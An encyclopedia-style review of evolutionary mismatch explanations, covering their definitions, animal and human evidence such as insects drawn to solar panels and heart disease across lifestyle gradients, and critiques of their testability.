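# Critiques of evolutionary mismatch explanations and adaptive reinterpretations of modern behavior

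## What a mismatch explanation claims

An evolutionary mismatch exists when a trait that evolved in one environment causes harm in another that it did not cause in the first. For example, newly hatched sea turtles reach the sea by crawling toward light, which on a dark beach comes off the water. Where people have built beach houses, the lamps draw the hatchlings inland and they die. Biologists explain many failures of wild animals in human-altered places this way. Researchers in medicine and psychology have extended the idea to people to explain obesity, heart disease, short sight, depression and loneliness. On this account, human bodies and minds evolved among small bands of hunter-gatherers and work badly among supermarkets, offices and screens. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since used the human case as a warning about trained machines. Few people dispute the turtle example,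 but the human claims are contested, and the arguments over them depend on a few terms that need exact definitions.

### Natural selection and its delay

Natural selection happens whenever individuals in a population differ, parents pass those differences to their offspring, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The variants that leave more become common. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution to later generations, averaged over the conditions its population meets so that it doesn't depend on one individual's luck. The philosophers Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, recall an old thought experiment about two identical organisms, one of which dies under a falling tree. The dead one leaves fewer offspring, but its traits didn't cause the difference, so the two are equally fit. Inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effects on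 the reproduction of its relatives. A grandmother past childbearing can still add to her inclusive fitness by feeding her grandchildren.

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines an adaptation as an inherited trait, typical of a species, that persisted because it solved some problem of survival or reproduction better than the alternatives did at the time. A trait can meet this definition whether or not it is useful now, because selection acts only on differences in reproduction that have already occurred.

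Adaptive lag is the delay between a change in the environment and a population's genetic response to it. A *Correction* (2025) to a paper on mismatch and disease describes the process genetically. Selection makes a gene variant common under the old conditions. The conditions then change quickly, and the variant now contributes to a trait that is useless or even causes disease, but it stays common until selection has had enough generations to remove it. How long that takes depends on the strength of selection, how heritable the trait is and whether better variants exist. Sometimes the lag never ends. RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to fix carbon, evolved before the air held much oxygen, which reacts with it in a damaging way. Living things still carry the enzyme, but have evolved other traits that limit the damage.

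### One trait, two environments and a harm

The clearest statement of what a mismatch explanation has to contain comes from Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, a tutorial that grew out of a project of more than forty scientists. It has four parts: a trait (T), the ancestral environment in which the trait evolved (E1), a novel environment (E2), and a harm that the trait does in E2 and did not do in E1. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, put the comparison more abstractly. Let *f* be some measure of how well an organism does. Then, in the tutorial's letters, there is a mismatch when

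*f*(T, E2) < *f*(T, E1).

A mismatch explanation compares the same trait in a past environment and a modern one, so it always includes a claim about the past. A count of sick people in a modern city is evidence only about the modern environment.

Aquatic insects are an unusually clear example of all four parts. Adults looking for ponds often lay their eggs on solar panels instead, where the eggs die. Gábor Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects find water by the polarized light it reflects. They measured reflections from panels and water and ran choice experiments with several species. The panels polarized reflected light more strongly than water does, and the insects preferred them. Adding white borders that do not polarize light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. This result is good evidence that polarized light attracts the insects to the panels. The trait is attraction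 to polarized reflections, E1 is natural water, E2 is glass and silicon, and the harm is lost offspring.

The trait need not have been useful in E1. Birds on remote islands often lose all fear of mammalian predators. Fearlessness may have saved them time, or mutations that reduced fear may have accumulated because no predators selected against them. Either way, it became disastrous when rats and cats arrived, and Lloyd and colleagues count both histories as mismatch. A mismatch must involve harm, however. Mice in a house without cats have no use for their defenses against cats, and Bourrat and Griffiths reject a rival definition that would call such mice mismatched.

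They also insist that the comparison be with the environment in which the trait evolved (E1). Another philosopher, Morris, had proposed comparing an organism's actual environment with the best possible one. They reply that almost everything alive would then count as mismatched, including whole rainforests on the nitrogen-poor soils where they evolved. Worse, the explanation would become circular, since "mismatch" would just be another word for the poor fit that needed explaining. When the comparison is with E1, the poor fit is explained by a cause, which is that conditions changed faster than the population could adapt.

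Human cases are seldom as clear as the insect ones. Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, may hardly have existed before agriculture, so it cannot be the trait that evolved in E1. Lloyd and colleagues treat it as the harm that arises when some older traits meet some part of the present diet, and researchers have to identify both. They also have to identify the population, which might be the small group that left Africa roughly 60,000 years ago or the people of one region who have eaten the same diet for 3,000 years. The choice changes what counts as ancestral.

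### Harm to fitness and harm to well-being

The measure *f* in the inequality can be fitness or well-being, and a trait can damage one without damaging the other. If a modern diet causes a heart attack at seventy, the victim's well-being clearly suffers, but the loss of fitness may be close to nothing because the victim's children are grown. A couple who use contraception, have no children and enjoy their lives have reduced their fitness, but perhaps not their well-being.

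Lloyd and colleagues accept either kind of harm. Bourrat and Griffiths report that explicit definitions in evolutionary medicine, the field that applies evolutionary theory to disease, consistently use fitness. Eaton, Konner and Shostak (1988) introduced the word "mismatch" in this sense in *Stone Agers in the Fast Lane*, and blamed mismatch for a group of chronic diseases that caused nearly 75 percent of deaths in affluent Western nations. They added that the discordance between genes and way of life "does not affect differential fertility", because the diseases mostly strike after the reproductive years. By a fitness definition, they described no mismatch, unless the early death of grandparents lowers their descendants' fitness.

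A more recent review, *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, takes the opposite position, that industrialization has lowered human fitness. Its evidence concerns reproductive, immune, cognitive and physical function. The reproductive evidence bears fairly directly on fitness. The inference from the rest is weaker, because people with poorer immune function or less stamina may still raise as many children in countries where medicine keeps nearly all of them alive. Eaton and colleagues noted that almost 80 percent of newborns in such countries could expect to reach 65.

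Many disputes about mismatch are about whether to measure harm by health or by reproductive success. Evidence that people in rich countries raise healthy children does not refute the claim that their diet gives them heart disease, nor does an epidemic of diabetes show that anyone leaves fewer descendants. The choice of measure also affects how long a mismatch should last. Selection removes a trait only to the extent that it reduces the number of offspring, so harms that occur late in life can persist for a very long time unless people change the environment.

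### Sugar, proxy rewards and supernormal stimuli

Animals cannot perceive their own fitness, but they seek things they can perceive, such as sweetness, warmth or the sight of a mate, because these were once associated with survival or reproduction. Such things are called proxy rewards. For humans, the usual example is the sweetness of sugar.

A mismatch explanation starts with a cue that was linked to fitness in the ancestral environment, such as the sweet taste of sugar. Food was often scarce, sweetness marked ripe fruit and other rich sources of energy, and whoever ate them at once got the calories before they were gone. Yong and colleagues write the resulting mechanism as an if-then rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. Manufacturers now put sugar into cheap food and drink all year round, and eating more of it no longer improves fitness. But people keep eating it because the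 rule responds only to taste, not to scarcity, health or reproduction. Yong and colleagues list metabolic and cardiovascular disorders among the results.

People can easily exaggerate how different the past was. Eaton and colleagues estimated that for the two to four months of the year when honey and other simple sugars were in season, Stone Age people could have eaten as much of them as people do now, but that they had almost none for the rest of the year. If that is right, what is new is less the amount of sugar people eat on a given day than the fact that they can eat it all year.

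*The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* (Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) distinguishes two ways a cue can mislead. A modern input may have lost its association with fitness, as sweetness has in a diet already full of calories, or it may differ in quantity and intensity from anything in the past. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does. For example, male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles in preference to female beetles because the bottles exaggerate the color, gloss, texture and size by which males recognize a mate. The solar panels are also supernormal stimuli. A sweetened drink arguably misleads in both ways, since it is sweeter than most wild fruit and the drinker does not need the energy.

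In all these cases the animal itself is functioning normally, and the beetle's visual system and the eater's palate work as they always did. A mismatch explanation therefore differs from a diagnosis of injury or defect. This is also why the proposed remedies often change the surroundings, for example by adding a white border to a panel or a shade to a beach lamp.

### Evolutionary and developmental mismatch

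"Mismatch" can also mean developmental mismatch, a misfit between the adult environment and the one for which early life prepared the body. Many organisms have adaptive plasticity, an evolved capacity to develop or behave differently in different conditions, in ways that raise fitness in each. Griffiths and Bourrat use the example of a water flea that grows armor when it detects chemical traces of predators. If its pool turns out to hold no predators, the flea has used resources for armor that it could have used for offspring.

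A flea can be wrongly armored even if its environment has not changed since its ancestors' day. Chemical traces are an imperfect guide, so even the best possible rule for using them will produce some wrongly armored fleas. Griffiths and Bourrat call this a simple developmental mismatch, in which the unlucky flea has fewer offspring but the rule still does best on average. They distinguish it from cases where a change in the environment has made the cue misleading for a whole population, so that the rule now fails systematically. In those cases, an evolutionary mismatch causes the developmental one.

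It can be hard to tell which has occurred. Late in the Second World War, the German occupation caused a seven-month famine in the Netherlands. People who were in the womb at the time later had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. Lloyd and colleagues interpret this as a plastic response to a misleading cue. Scarcity before birth once predicted scarcity afterward, so the fetus prepared for it, but the child grew up with plenty. They acknowledge that hunger might instead have disrupted normal development. Bourrat and Griffiths point out a third possibility, ordinary error like the water flea's. Higher disease rates alone are consistent with all three explanations. Researchers have likewise proposed both an inherited and a developmental explanation for type 2 diabetes, a "thrifty genotype" passed down from ancestors and a "thrifty phenotype" set before birth.

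Hoogland and Ploeger (2022), in *Two Different Mismatches*, judge the evidence for developmental mismatch strong in animals. In one experiment, researchers reared female mice in stressful or enriched conditions, then divided each group between harsh and pleasant adult surroundings. Mice whose early and adult conditions matched were more social and less anxious than the rest, even when both conditions were bad. The results in people are mixed. Several studies found that the harms of early and later adversity add up, the opposite of what should happen if early hardship prepared people for later hardship. The distinction between evolutionary and developmental mismatch matters for testing because an evolutionary mismatch should harm people more or less regardless of how they grew up, while the harm of a developmental mismatch depends on the individual's early life.

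### From the cave man to "mismatch"

The idea of mismatch is much older than the term. Bourrat and Griffiths find it in 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn discussed a "Theory of the Cave Man in the Modern City" in connection with poor mental health. Ogburn was more cautious than many of his successors. He thought human inheritance had probably changed little since the last ice age, but he noted that culture might have adjusted to human nature in the meantime, and that nobody knew much about the cave man's mind.

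Mid-century evolutionary biologists took for granted that adaptation lags behind environmental change, and Ernst Mayr wrote in 1942 of "evolutionary traps". In 1958 the geneticist James Neel applied the idea to diet, arguing that the fat and salt in modern food put new selection pressures on human metabolism and reduced reproductive fitness. He suspected that Europeans had already partly adapted. In 1969 the psychologist John Bowlby introduced the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", or EEA, and argued that no civilized environment matches the one in which human behavior evolved. Careful writers now use the term for the sum of the selection pressures that shaped a given trait as it evolved, though researchers disagree about whether those pressures can be reconstructed.

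Eaton and colleagues first used "mismatch" for this kind of lag in 1988, and they identified the resulting harm as chronic disease rather than lost fitness, as Neel had. George Williams and Randolph Nesse took up the word in "The Dawn of Darwinian Medicine" (1991) and in their book *Why We Get Sick* (1994), which presented mismatch as one of several evolutionary reasons people are vulnerable to disease, along with trade-offs and historical constraints. About a decade after Eaton and colleagues introduced the word, the ethologist Patrick Bateson applied it to development. Konner and Eaton wrote in *Hunter‐gatherer diets and activity as a model for health promotion* (2023) that their effort "has always been controversial".

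Critics have raised three objections. Some hold that claims about the ancestral past cannot be tested. Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) reject this charge in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*. Others hold that people adjust flexibly to new conditions, so much modern behavior still raises fitness. Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, uses the term "mismatch resistance" for traits that keep their value in radically different surroundings. Others, including Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown, argue that people change their surroundings to suit themselves, a process called niche construction, and that this keeps the lag between evolved traits and the environment small.

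## The case for mismatch

Defenders of mismatch explanations usually start with animals, because researchers can change a cue and observe how the animals respond. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd and colleagues argue that some mismatches are as well documented as any fact in science, citing aquatic insects that lay eggs on solar panels. Arguments about people follow the same logic, but researchers usually can't test them with experiments.

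### Insects on solar panels

Direct sunlight vibrates in all directions across its path. After it reflects off smooth water or glass, it vibrates mostly in one plane and is called polarized light. People see this light only as glare, which polarized sunglasses reduce by filtering out the horizontal waves, according to Michigan State University's *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010). More than 300 species of aquatic insects use polarized light to find lakes and rivers. Light reflected from water is typically 15 to 90 percent polarized at the angle where the effect is strongest, according to *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*.

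In choice experiments published in 2010, Gábor Horváth and colleagues compared how many insects came to plain black surfaces and to surfaces divided by white lines. Enviweb's summary, *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels*, gives the results as ratios, where a ratio of 10 means that ten times as many insects came to the plain surface as to the one with white lines.

| Insect | Black test surface: plain vs. divided by white tape | Solar panel: plain black vs. white grid |
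|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| Caddis flies | 26.5 | not given |
| Long-legged flies | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Horseflies | not given | 8.7 |

The often-quoted 10- to 26-fold reduction therefore comes from the test surfaces. The effect on real panels was smaller, but still large for a change that reduced the panel's output by about 1.8 percent. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that the white lines also help by breaking up the surface, since the insects evolved to look for fairly large bodies of water.

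The team measured only attraction, not lost offspring or population size. An insect that lays its eggs on dry glass obviously wastes them, but the university's warning that local populations could collapse was a prediction.

### Heart disease and exercise

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up in ancestral or modern environments, so they compare industrialized countries with subsistence-level populations, which get most of their food by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, consider heart and artery disease the best-supported human case of mismatch. It is the leading cause of death worldwide but remarkably rare in subsistence-level populations, where blood pressure and cholesterol also rise little with age. Lea, Clark and colleagues caution that people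 in these populations are not ancestors. They resemble ancestral populations in some important ways, since they eat little processed food, move a great deal and rarely see a doctor.

Physical activity is the difference that researchers understand best. Adults in these communities get 5 to 10 times as much each day as adults in industrialized countries. Exercise makes the body produce more nitric oxide, keeps arteries elastic and reduces inflammation, all of which protect against heart disease. Lea and colleagues also use data on 661,137 adults in the United States and Europe, which relate weekly minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise to the risk of death at a given age. They place the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, at 944 minutes a week on the same scale and the Tsimane of Bolivia at 924, or about two and a quarter hours a day for both groups. People in industrialized countries who are this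 active have similarly low rates of heart disease.

Foragers and office workers also differ in sanitation, medical care and age. This last comparison reduces many of those differences because the active and inactive people live in the same countries. But people who are already ill exercise less, which would make exercise look more protective than it is. Exercise's known effects on arteries make it unlikely that this bias explains the whole pattern. Lea and colleagues expect diet and social inequality to matter too.

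### One people, several ways of life

A better comparison holds ancestry roughly constant. The Turkana are traditionally nomadic herders in the desert of northwest Kenya, whose traditional diet is about 80 percent animal products, mainly milk, meat and blood. In recent decades many have moved to cities in central Kenya, while others have stayed in the countryside but given up herding. Lea et al. (2020) interviewed Turkana adults from all three groups and measured signs of heart and metabolic health. If genes alone explained the herders' low rates of heart disease, their relatives in the cities should be about as healthy.

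The dataset description *Cardio-metabolic biomarkers measured across a lifestyle gradient* reports poor heart and metabolic health among Turkana who moved to cities, partly because they had shifted to diets high in refined carbohydrates. Urban Turkana have more body fat, higher cholesterol and higher blood pressure. Being born in a city also independently predicted worse adult health, so the researchers expect lifelong city dwellers to run the greatest risk. Developmental mismatch would instead predict the greatest risk for people who grew up in the desert and then moved, because their early lives prepared them for different conditions.

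Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, using data on 3,692 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia, some of whom still forage and farm in the rainforest. They built ten lifestyle scales, covering factors such as housing, possessions, diet and schooling, and tested how well each predicted 16 measures of health. In both groups, electricity, sewage, building materials and purchased goods predicted health better than diet did.

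This result supports the general claim that industrialized life harms health, but it weakens the simpler claim that food is the main cause. Electric light and a solid roof presumably don't damage arteries themselves, and Watowich and colleagues suspect that they indicate how long people have lived in a market economy and how little they move. *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient*, another study of the Orang Asli, found that people who took more steps and spent less time inactive had less body fat and less diabetes, which fits the suggestion about movement. The diet scales were also crude, since the one for purchased food counted only sugar, salt and cooking oil.

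The change can begin well before anyone reaches a city. *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health* (Swanson, Bethancourt and colleagues, 2023) examined 225 Daasanach adults, semi-nomadic herders in northern Kenya whose communities lay up to 33 kilometers from a market. Those who lived closer to a market had higher blood pressure. But the herding life also involved serious hardship. More than half of the women under 40 were underweight, and households far from markets were more often short of food and water. About a quarter of all the adults had high blood pressure, which is low by Western standards but not negligible.

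All these studies compare different people at one time. Turkana who move to a city may already differ from those who stay, for example in wealth or health, and only measuring the same people before and after a move could rule that out. Even so, the same pattern appears in herders in Kenya and forest peoples in Malaysia, which makes it hard to attribute to local circumstances.

Most of this evidence concerns health, but *Socioeconomic status effects on health vary*, a study of wealth among the Turkana, also counted surviving children. Richer herders had more of them than poorer herders, whereas richer city dwellers had fewer than their poorer neighbors, along with worse heart and metabolic health. This reversal in the link between wealth and reproductive success, from the older way of life to the newer one, is consistent with a mismatch in fitness, though it could have other causes.

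### A gene variant with two effects

Lea and colleagues also want to see a mechanism, ideally a gene variant that selection once favored and that now causes disease. This would be a genotype-by-environment interaction, in which a variant's effects depend on the environment. Their clearest example is the gene *APOL1*. Certain variants of it protect people against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread in Africa. Selection therefore made these variants common in African populations, and many African Americans have inherited them. In the United States, which has no tsetse flies, the protection is useless, but the variants raise the risk of kidney disease.

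Lea and colleagues describe the kidney risk only for African Americans. If the variants also damage kidneys in Africa, the harm is not new. Protection against parasites would once have outweighed it, and people no longer exposed to the parasites would have lost that benefit while still facing the kidney risk. Carriers would still do worse relative to other people than they did in the ancestral environment, so this would be a mismatch under a definition based on overall fitness, but not under one that requires a new harm.

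Lea and colleagues know of "only a handful of clear cases" of this kind, among them a variant of *CREBRF* in Samoans that affects obesity. Searches of very large health datasets, such as the UK Biobank, have found few interactions between genes and lifestyle. There is some indirect support. Variants that raise the risk of heart or autoimmune disease show signs of past selection more often than other variants do. The *E4* variant of *APOE*, which raises the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease in industrialized countries, may benefit cholesterol and cognition where infections are common and obesity is rare. For most common diseases, though, defenders can show that the environment matters but cannot name the genes involved.

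### Why mental mechanisms should change slowly

The psychological version of mismatch depends on the claim that the mind evolves slowly. Yong and colleagues describe the mind as a large set of if-then rules, like the one for eating sweet food, and say that such traits typically take thousands of generations to evolve. The best-known reason comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology. They argued around 1990 that a complex mechanism needs many genes that work together, and that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation.

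Suppose a mechanism needs ten gene variants, and half the population carries each one independently. Only one person in 1,024 (½ to the tenth power) would have all ten. If the mechanism worked only when complete, it would almost never appear, and the children of people who had it would usually lack it. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that the genes for complex mechanisms must be nearly universal in a species. Selection therefore has to build such a mechanism piece by piece, and each piece has to become common before the next can depend on it.

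Each step is slow. In the simplest model, if a variant gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 percent per generation. The variant then takes about 1,450 generations, or roughly 36,000 years at 25 years per generation, to spread from one person in 20,000 to 99 percent of the population. Farming began only about 400 generations ago, and industry eight or nine. On these figures, there has not been enough time for a new mental organ for city life to evolve. Li, van Vugt and Colarelli rely on the same lag between environmental change and adaptation when they argue that old mechanisms now receive misleading cues.

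Defenders know that some human traits have changed faster. The ability of many adults to digest milk spread within the last 10,000 years, but that required only a change in how one gene is regulated. The argument is strong against the rapid appearance of new complex mechanisms but much weaker against adjustments to old ones. For example, selection could make people somewhat more tolerant of strangers by shifting the frequencies of many existing genetic variants of small effect.

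Even if the mechanisms have hardly changed, researchers have to show that a particular one causes a particular modern problem. In *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, Yong and Kanazawa (2025) trace loneliness in cities to a past in which people lived in kin-based groups of up to about 150. They also suggest that the restlessness and impulsiveness of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder may once have helped nomadic foragers, and that the unnatural demands of school turn these traits into a disorder. Both ideas are plausible, but the slow evolution of complex mechanisms does not by itself support either, because it would be just as true if loneliness came from poverty or bad housing.

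### Has industry lowered human fitness?

Daniel Longman and Colin Shaw argue in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* that industrialization has lowered human fitness, one of the broadest recent claims for mismatch. They do not expect genetic evidence yet, because too few generations have passed, so they infer the loss from measurements of how well bodies and minds work.

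Sperm concentration fell by 51.6 percent worldwide between 1973 and 2018. Longman and Shaw connect the fall with rising air pollution. Other studies do find poorer sperm in men exposed to more pollution or pesticides, but two trends over the same decades could easily have separate causes. A study of 345,143 people in the Netherlands found more infections in neighborhoods with less greenery, although in China tuberculosis and malaria were more common in greener places. Experiments that compare city and forest walks usually last an hour or less, and one result on immune cells came from a sample of 12. Longman and Shaw complain of a "scarcity of high-quality, reproducible studies" and ask for exposures of days rather than minutes.

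Longman, Todorova and colleagues have since run their own test, reported in *Outpaced by industry* (2026). Twenty-five healthy adults spent 90 minutes in an industrialized setting and, on another occasion, 90 minutes in a forest, in random order. After each visit they cycled to exhaustion in a laboratory. They lasted an average of 13.5 minutes after the industrial setting and 14.6 after the forest, a difference of about 8 percent that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). Heart and lung measurements during the ride did not differ significantly. After the industrial setting, participants were in a worse mood and stopped cycling at a lower level of perceived effort.

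The experiment is good evidence that a short stay in an unpleasant place can reduce how long people are willing to pedal, though the participants knew where they had been and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Longman and colleagues are more cautious than the earlier review, saying that there may be "potential consequences for evolutionary fitness". Nobody has measured the several further steps needed to link a minute of cycling to having fewer descendants.

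### Does technology always end in mismatch?

Yong and Kanazawa go further, arguing that nearly every important technology eventually produces a mismatch. They define an evolutionary match as a change that solves an adaptive problem without creating another. The first houses may have qualified, since they kept out predators and bad weather, but people later added sofas, televisions and remote controls and became unfit. In their account, mismatches arise in three ways. Societies design solutions for their least capable members and so oversupply everyone else, as supermarkets do with food. Technologies also overstimulate evolved responses, as junk food and pornography do, or leave useful capacities idle, as cars do by replacing walking. People then invent more technologies to deal with the results, and these produce new mismatches.

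The paper collects examples and earlier studies but offers no new data for the general claim. Its examples vary widely in quality. The claim that inactivity is harmful is well supported by the heart disease evidence. The paper also attributes part of the obesity epidemic to microwave ovens, on the grounds that people who eat cold food burn calories warming it. But heating a kilogram of refrigerated food from 5°C to body temperature takes only about 32 kilocalories, a little over 1 percent of what an adult eats in a day, and people heated their food long before microwaves existed.

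The claim that mismatch is everywhere also depends largely on how mismatch is defined. Yong and Kanazawa hold that the size of the effect on fitness does not matter, so a house that saves its owner's life is still a mismatch if it later makes the owner sedentary. They count medicine as a mismatch too, because it keeps people alive who would otherwise have died and brings new problems, such as the illnesses of old age. Mismatch is usually judged by comparing fitness in two environments. By that standard, a technology that keeps children alive to become parents improves the fit between people and their surroundings, whatever its side effects. Under Yong and Kanazawa's definition, only a technology with no harmful side effects could be a match, and few important inventions could meet that standard, whether or not human nature has adapted to them.

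## The objection that mismatch claims cannot be tested

In *Just So Stories* (1902), Rudyard Kipling told children how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould borrowed the title in 1978 to mock evolutionary explanations that were supported only by their plausibility. Critics have since used the phrase against mismatch claims, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that biologists replace every failed story with a new one, and others mean that nobody can know what ancestral minds were like. The phrase can also mean that the evidence fits several stories equally well, or that "mismatch" is an excuse for the failure of a predicted benefit to appear. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

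### Replacing one story with another

Gould and Lewontin (1979) made the best-known version of this objection in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They wrote that they would object less to adaptive explanations if biologists could, in principle, reject one for lack of evidence. They argued that in practice, when one adaptive story fails, biologists invent another.

Gould and Lewontin discuss an experiment in which David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterward. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, less fiercely, their own mates. The later times, they attacked much less. Barash reasoned that a male gains most by driving off rivals before the eggs are laid, when another male could still father the chicks he raises. Gould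 and Lewontin offered a simpler explanation, that by the second visit the male had learned the model was a dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not.

Another team then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates. The team still accepted Barash's explanation, and conjectured that replacement mates are scarcer among eastern bluebirds, which makes aggression too risky for males. They concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

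Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists overlook byproducts. When builders set a dome on round arches, they leave tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. The mosaics in St. Mark's in Venice fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the pictures. Similarly, *Tyrannosaurus* may have had tiny front legs only because of how its head and hind legs grew, even if it then found a use for them. Biologists can test that idea by studying how the sizes of different body parts change together.

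Byproducts are less of a problem for mismatch explanations than for most adaptive explanations. A mismatched trait need not have been useful in the past, so a researcher can be wrong about what the trait was for and still be right that it is mismatched.

The complaint about replacement stories is more serious. Queller (1995) called the spandrels paper a polemic and held that other biologists had already answered its arguments. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd and colleagues reply that "just-so story" is only another name for an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out untested. They add that evolutionary thinking suggests tests nobody would otherwise run. For example, someone who suspects that grain contributes to artery disease might feed it to rodent species that don't normally eat it. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses an idea merely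 because it is untested. But Gould and Lewontin also objected to what researchers do after a test fails, and the second bluebird team had run a test.

A better answer would be a list of evolutionary hypotheses that researchers have tested and given up, which Costello and colleagues provide. They call a hypothesis falsifiable if it leads to a concrete prediction that obtainable evidence could contradict, and if the hypothesis could not be true when that prediction is false. They describe three hypotheses that met this standard and failed:

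- **Women's preferences shift at ovulation.** On this view, women prefer more masculine men on fertile days because such men offer better genes. Early studies agreed. Later ones mostly did not, including one that followed 584 women and found no link between ovulation and a preference for masculine faces. In 2023 some of the idea's originators conceded that the early claims were "likely too bold".
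- **Men are readier to commit rape when they lack other chances to mate.** In a study of 156 young men, those with more consensual partners were more likely to report having used force, the reverse of the prediction.
- **Genes for male homosexuality persist because gay men help their relatives raise children.** Evidence that they give more help is mixed at best.

The first case is not fully settled, since one review of 50 studies found small shifts in what women want from a short-term partner. Still, the list is good evidence that evolutionary psychologists sometimes abandon an attractive idea. But none of the three is a mismatch claim. They predict how people should behave now, whereas a mismatch claim also compares the present with a past that nobody can observe.

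### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith thinks this lack of evidence about the past is fatal to evolutionary psychology. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) and a shorter essay for ProSocial World, *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), she argues that evolutionary psychologists must show three things about any mental mechanism they propose: that it does the same job as some ancestral mechanism, that it is descended from that mechanism, and that selection favored the ancestral mechanism for doing that job. Smith calls this the matching problem and believes nobody can solve it.

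Resemblance alone is not enough, because similar experiences can produce similar brains. Smith's example is a region of the cortex associated with reading. Writing is less than 6,000 years old, too recent for selection to have built a brain region for it, so the region must develop as each person learns to read. If everyone could read and nobody remembered a time before books, psychologists might easily mistake reading for an adaptation.

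Biologists usually settle such questions with fossils, experiments, comparisons between related species, and models of which design would work best. Smith argues that these methods fail for the human mind because thoughts leave no clear fossils, the necessary experiments would usually be unethical or impossible, and humans have no living relatives close enough for a reliable comparison. She also thinks psychologists cannot work out the mechanisms from the problems ancestors faced, because "avoiding predators" might be one problem or dozens of smaller ones, and there is no principled way to decide how many mechanisms it required.

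The philosopher David Buller makes a related argument in Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*. Every sexual species has to attract mates, but male bowerbirds do it by building, hangingflies by offering captured prey and sedge warblers by singing. The general problem of attracting mates is therefore a poor guide to what human ancestors evolved to do. A more detailed description of the problem would be more useful, but it would be guesswork, because so little evidence survives about the social lives of early humans.

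The biologist Jerry Coyne replied to Smith in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), published on the website Why Evolution Is True. He argues that her standard is so strict that ordinary evolutionary biology could not meet it either. Biologists draw up family trees of species without fossils of every common ancestor, and they accept the tree that best explains the evidence. Psychologists can likewise gain or lose confidence in a hypothesis by testing its consequences. For instance, if male jealousy evolved because men cannot be sure which children are theirs, it should appear even in societies where people don't connect sex with reproduction. Coyne still says that a lot of the field consists of untestable storytelling, often with samples that are too small.

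In a reply on ProSocial World, the anthropologist Edward Hagen takes a counterexample from Smith's own paper. Smith accepts that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals and birds have it. Hagen points out that this solves the matching problem, because if related species share a trait by descent, their common ancestor had it too, and so did every human ancestor since. The same reasoning could work for spatial memory or the attachment between mothers and infants. He concedes that it does not work for traits found only in humans, such as language, where the genetic evidence is so far only suggestive.

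Buller explains why human evidence alone rarely fills this gap. Researchers learned what the sickle cell gene is for by comparing populations with and without it and finding that it is common where malaria is. But evolutionary psychologists say the mechanisms they study are universal, which leaves no population without them to compare.

Costello and colleagues answer Smith by pointing to predictions about living people. If disgust evolved to protect people from disease, signs of infection should disgust people more than harmless things do, and should do so across cultures. Studies support both predictions. Such a close fit between a mechanism and a problem is hard to explain in other ways, so this is decent evidence that disgust is an adaptation, but it does not show that disgust does any new harm today.

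Smith's objection is therefore weak against mismatch claims about arteries or the taste for sweet food, since humans share these traits with other primates. Mismatch claims also need less than she asks for, because they don't require that selection favored the trait for a particular function. Her objection is much stronger against the claims psychologists often make that a distinctively human thought or feeling once had a specific use.

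### Rival explanations of depression

*The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (Maung, 2024) extends Smith's argument to mental disorders such as depression and sets out three competing types of evolutionary explanation.

| Explanation | What evolved | What is happening in depression |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | A mechanism that regulates sadness after a loss | The mechanism has failed |
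| Mismatch | Low mood that kept people out of fights with dominant group members, or stopped them from switching projects too soon | The mechanism works, but no longer helps |
| Persistence | A tendency to concentrate on a difficult social problem until it is solved | The mechanism works and still helps |

Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the ancestral mechanism did. Maung contrasts depression with heart failure, which doctors can confidently call a breakdown. Fossils show that early vertebrates had similar hearts, living vertebrates have them too, and models show why certain hearts pump efficiently. There is no comparable evidence for the guilt and shame of a depressed person.

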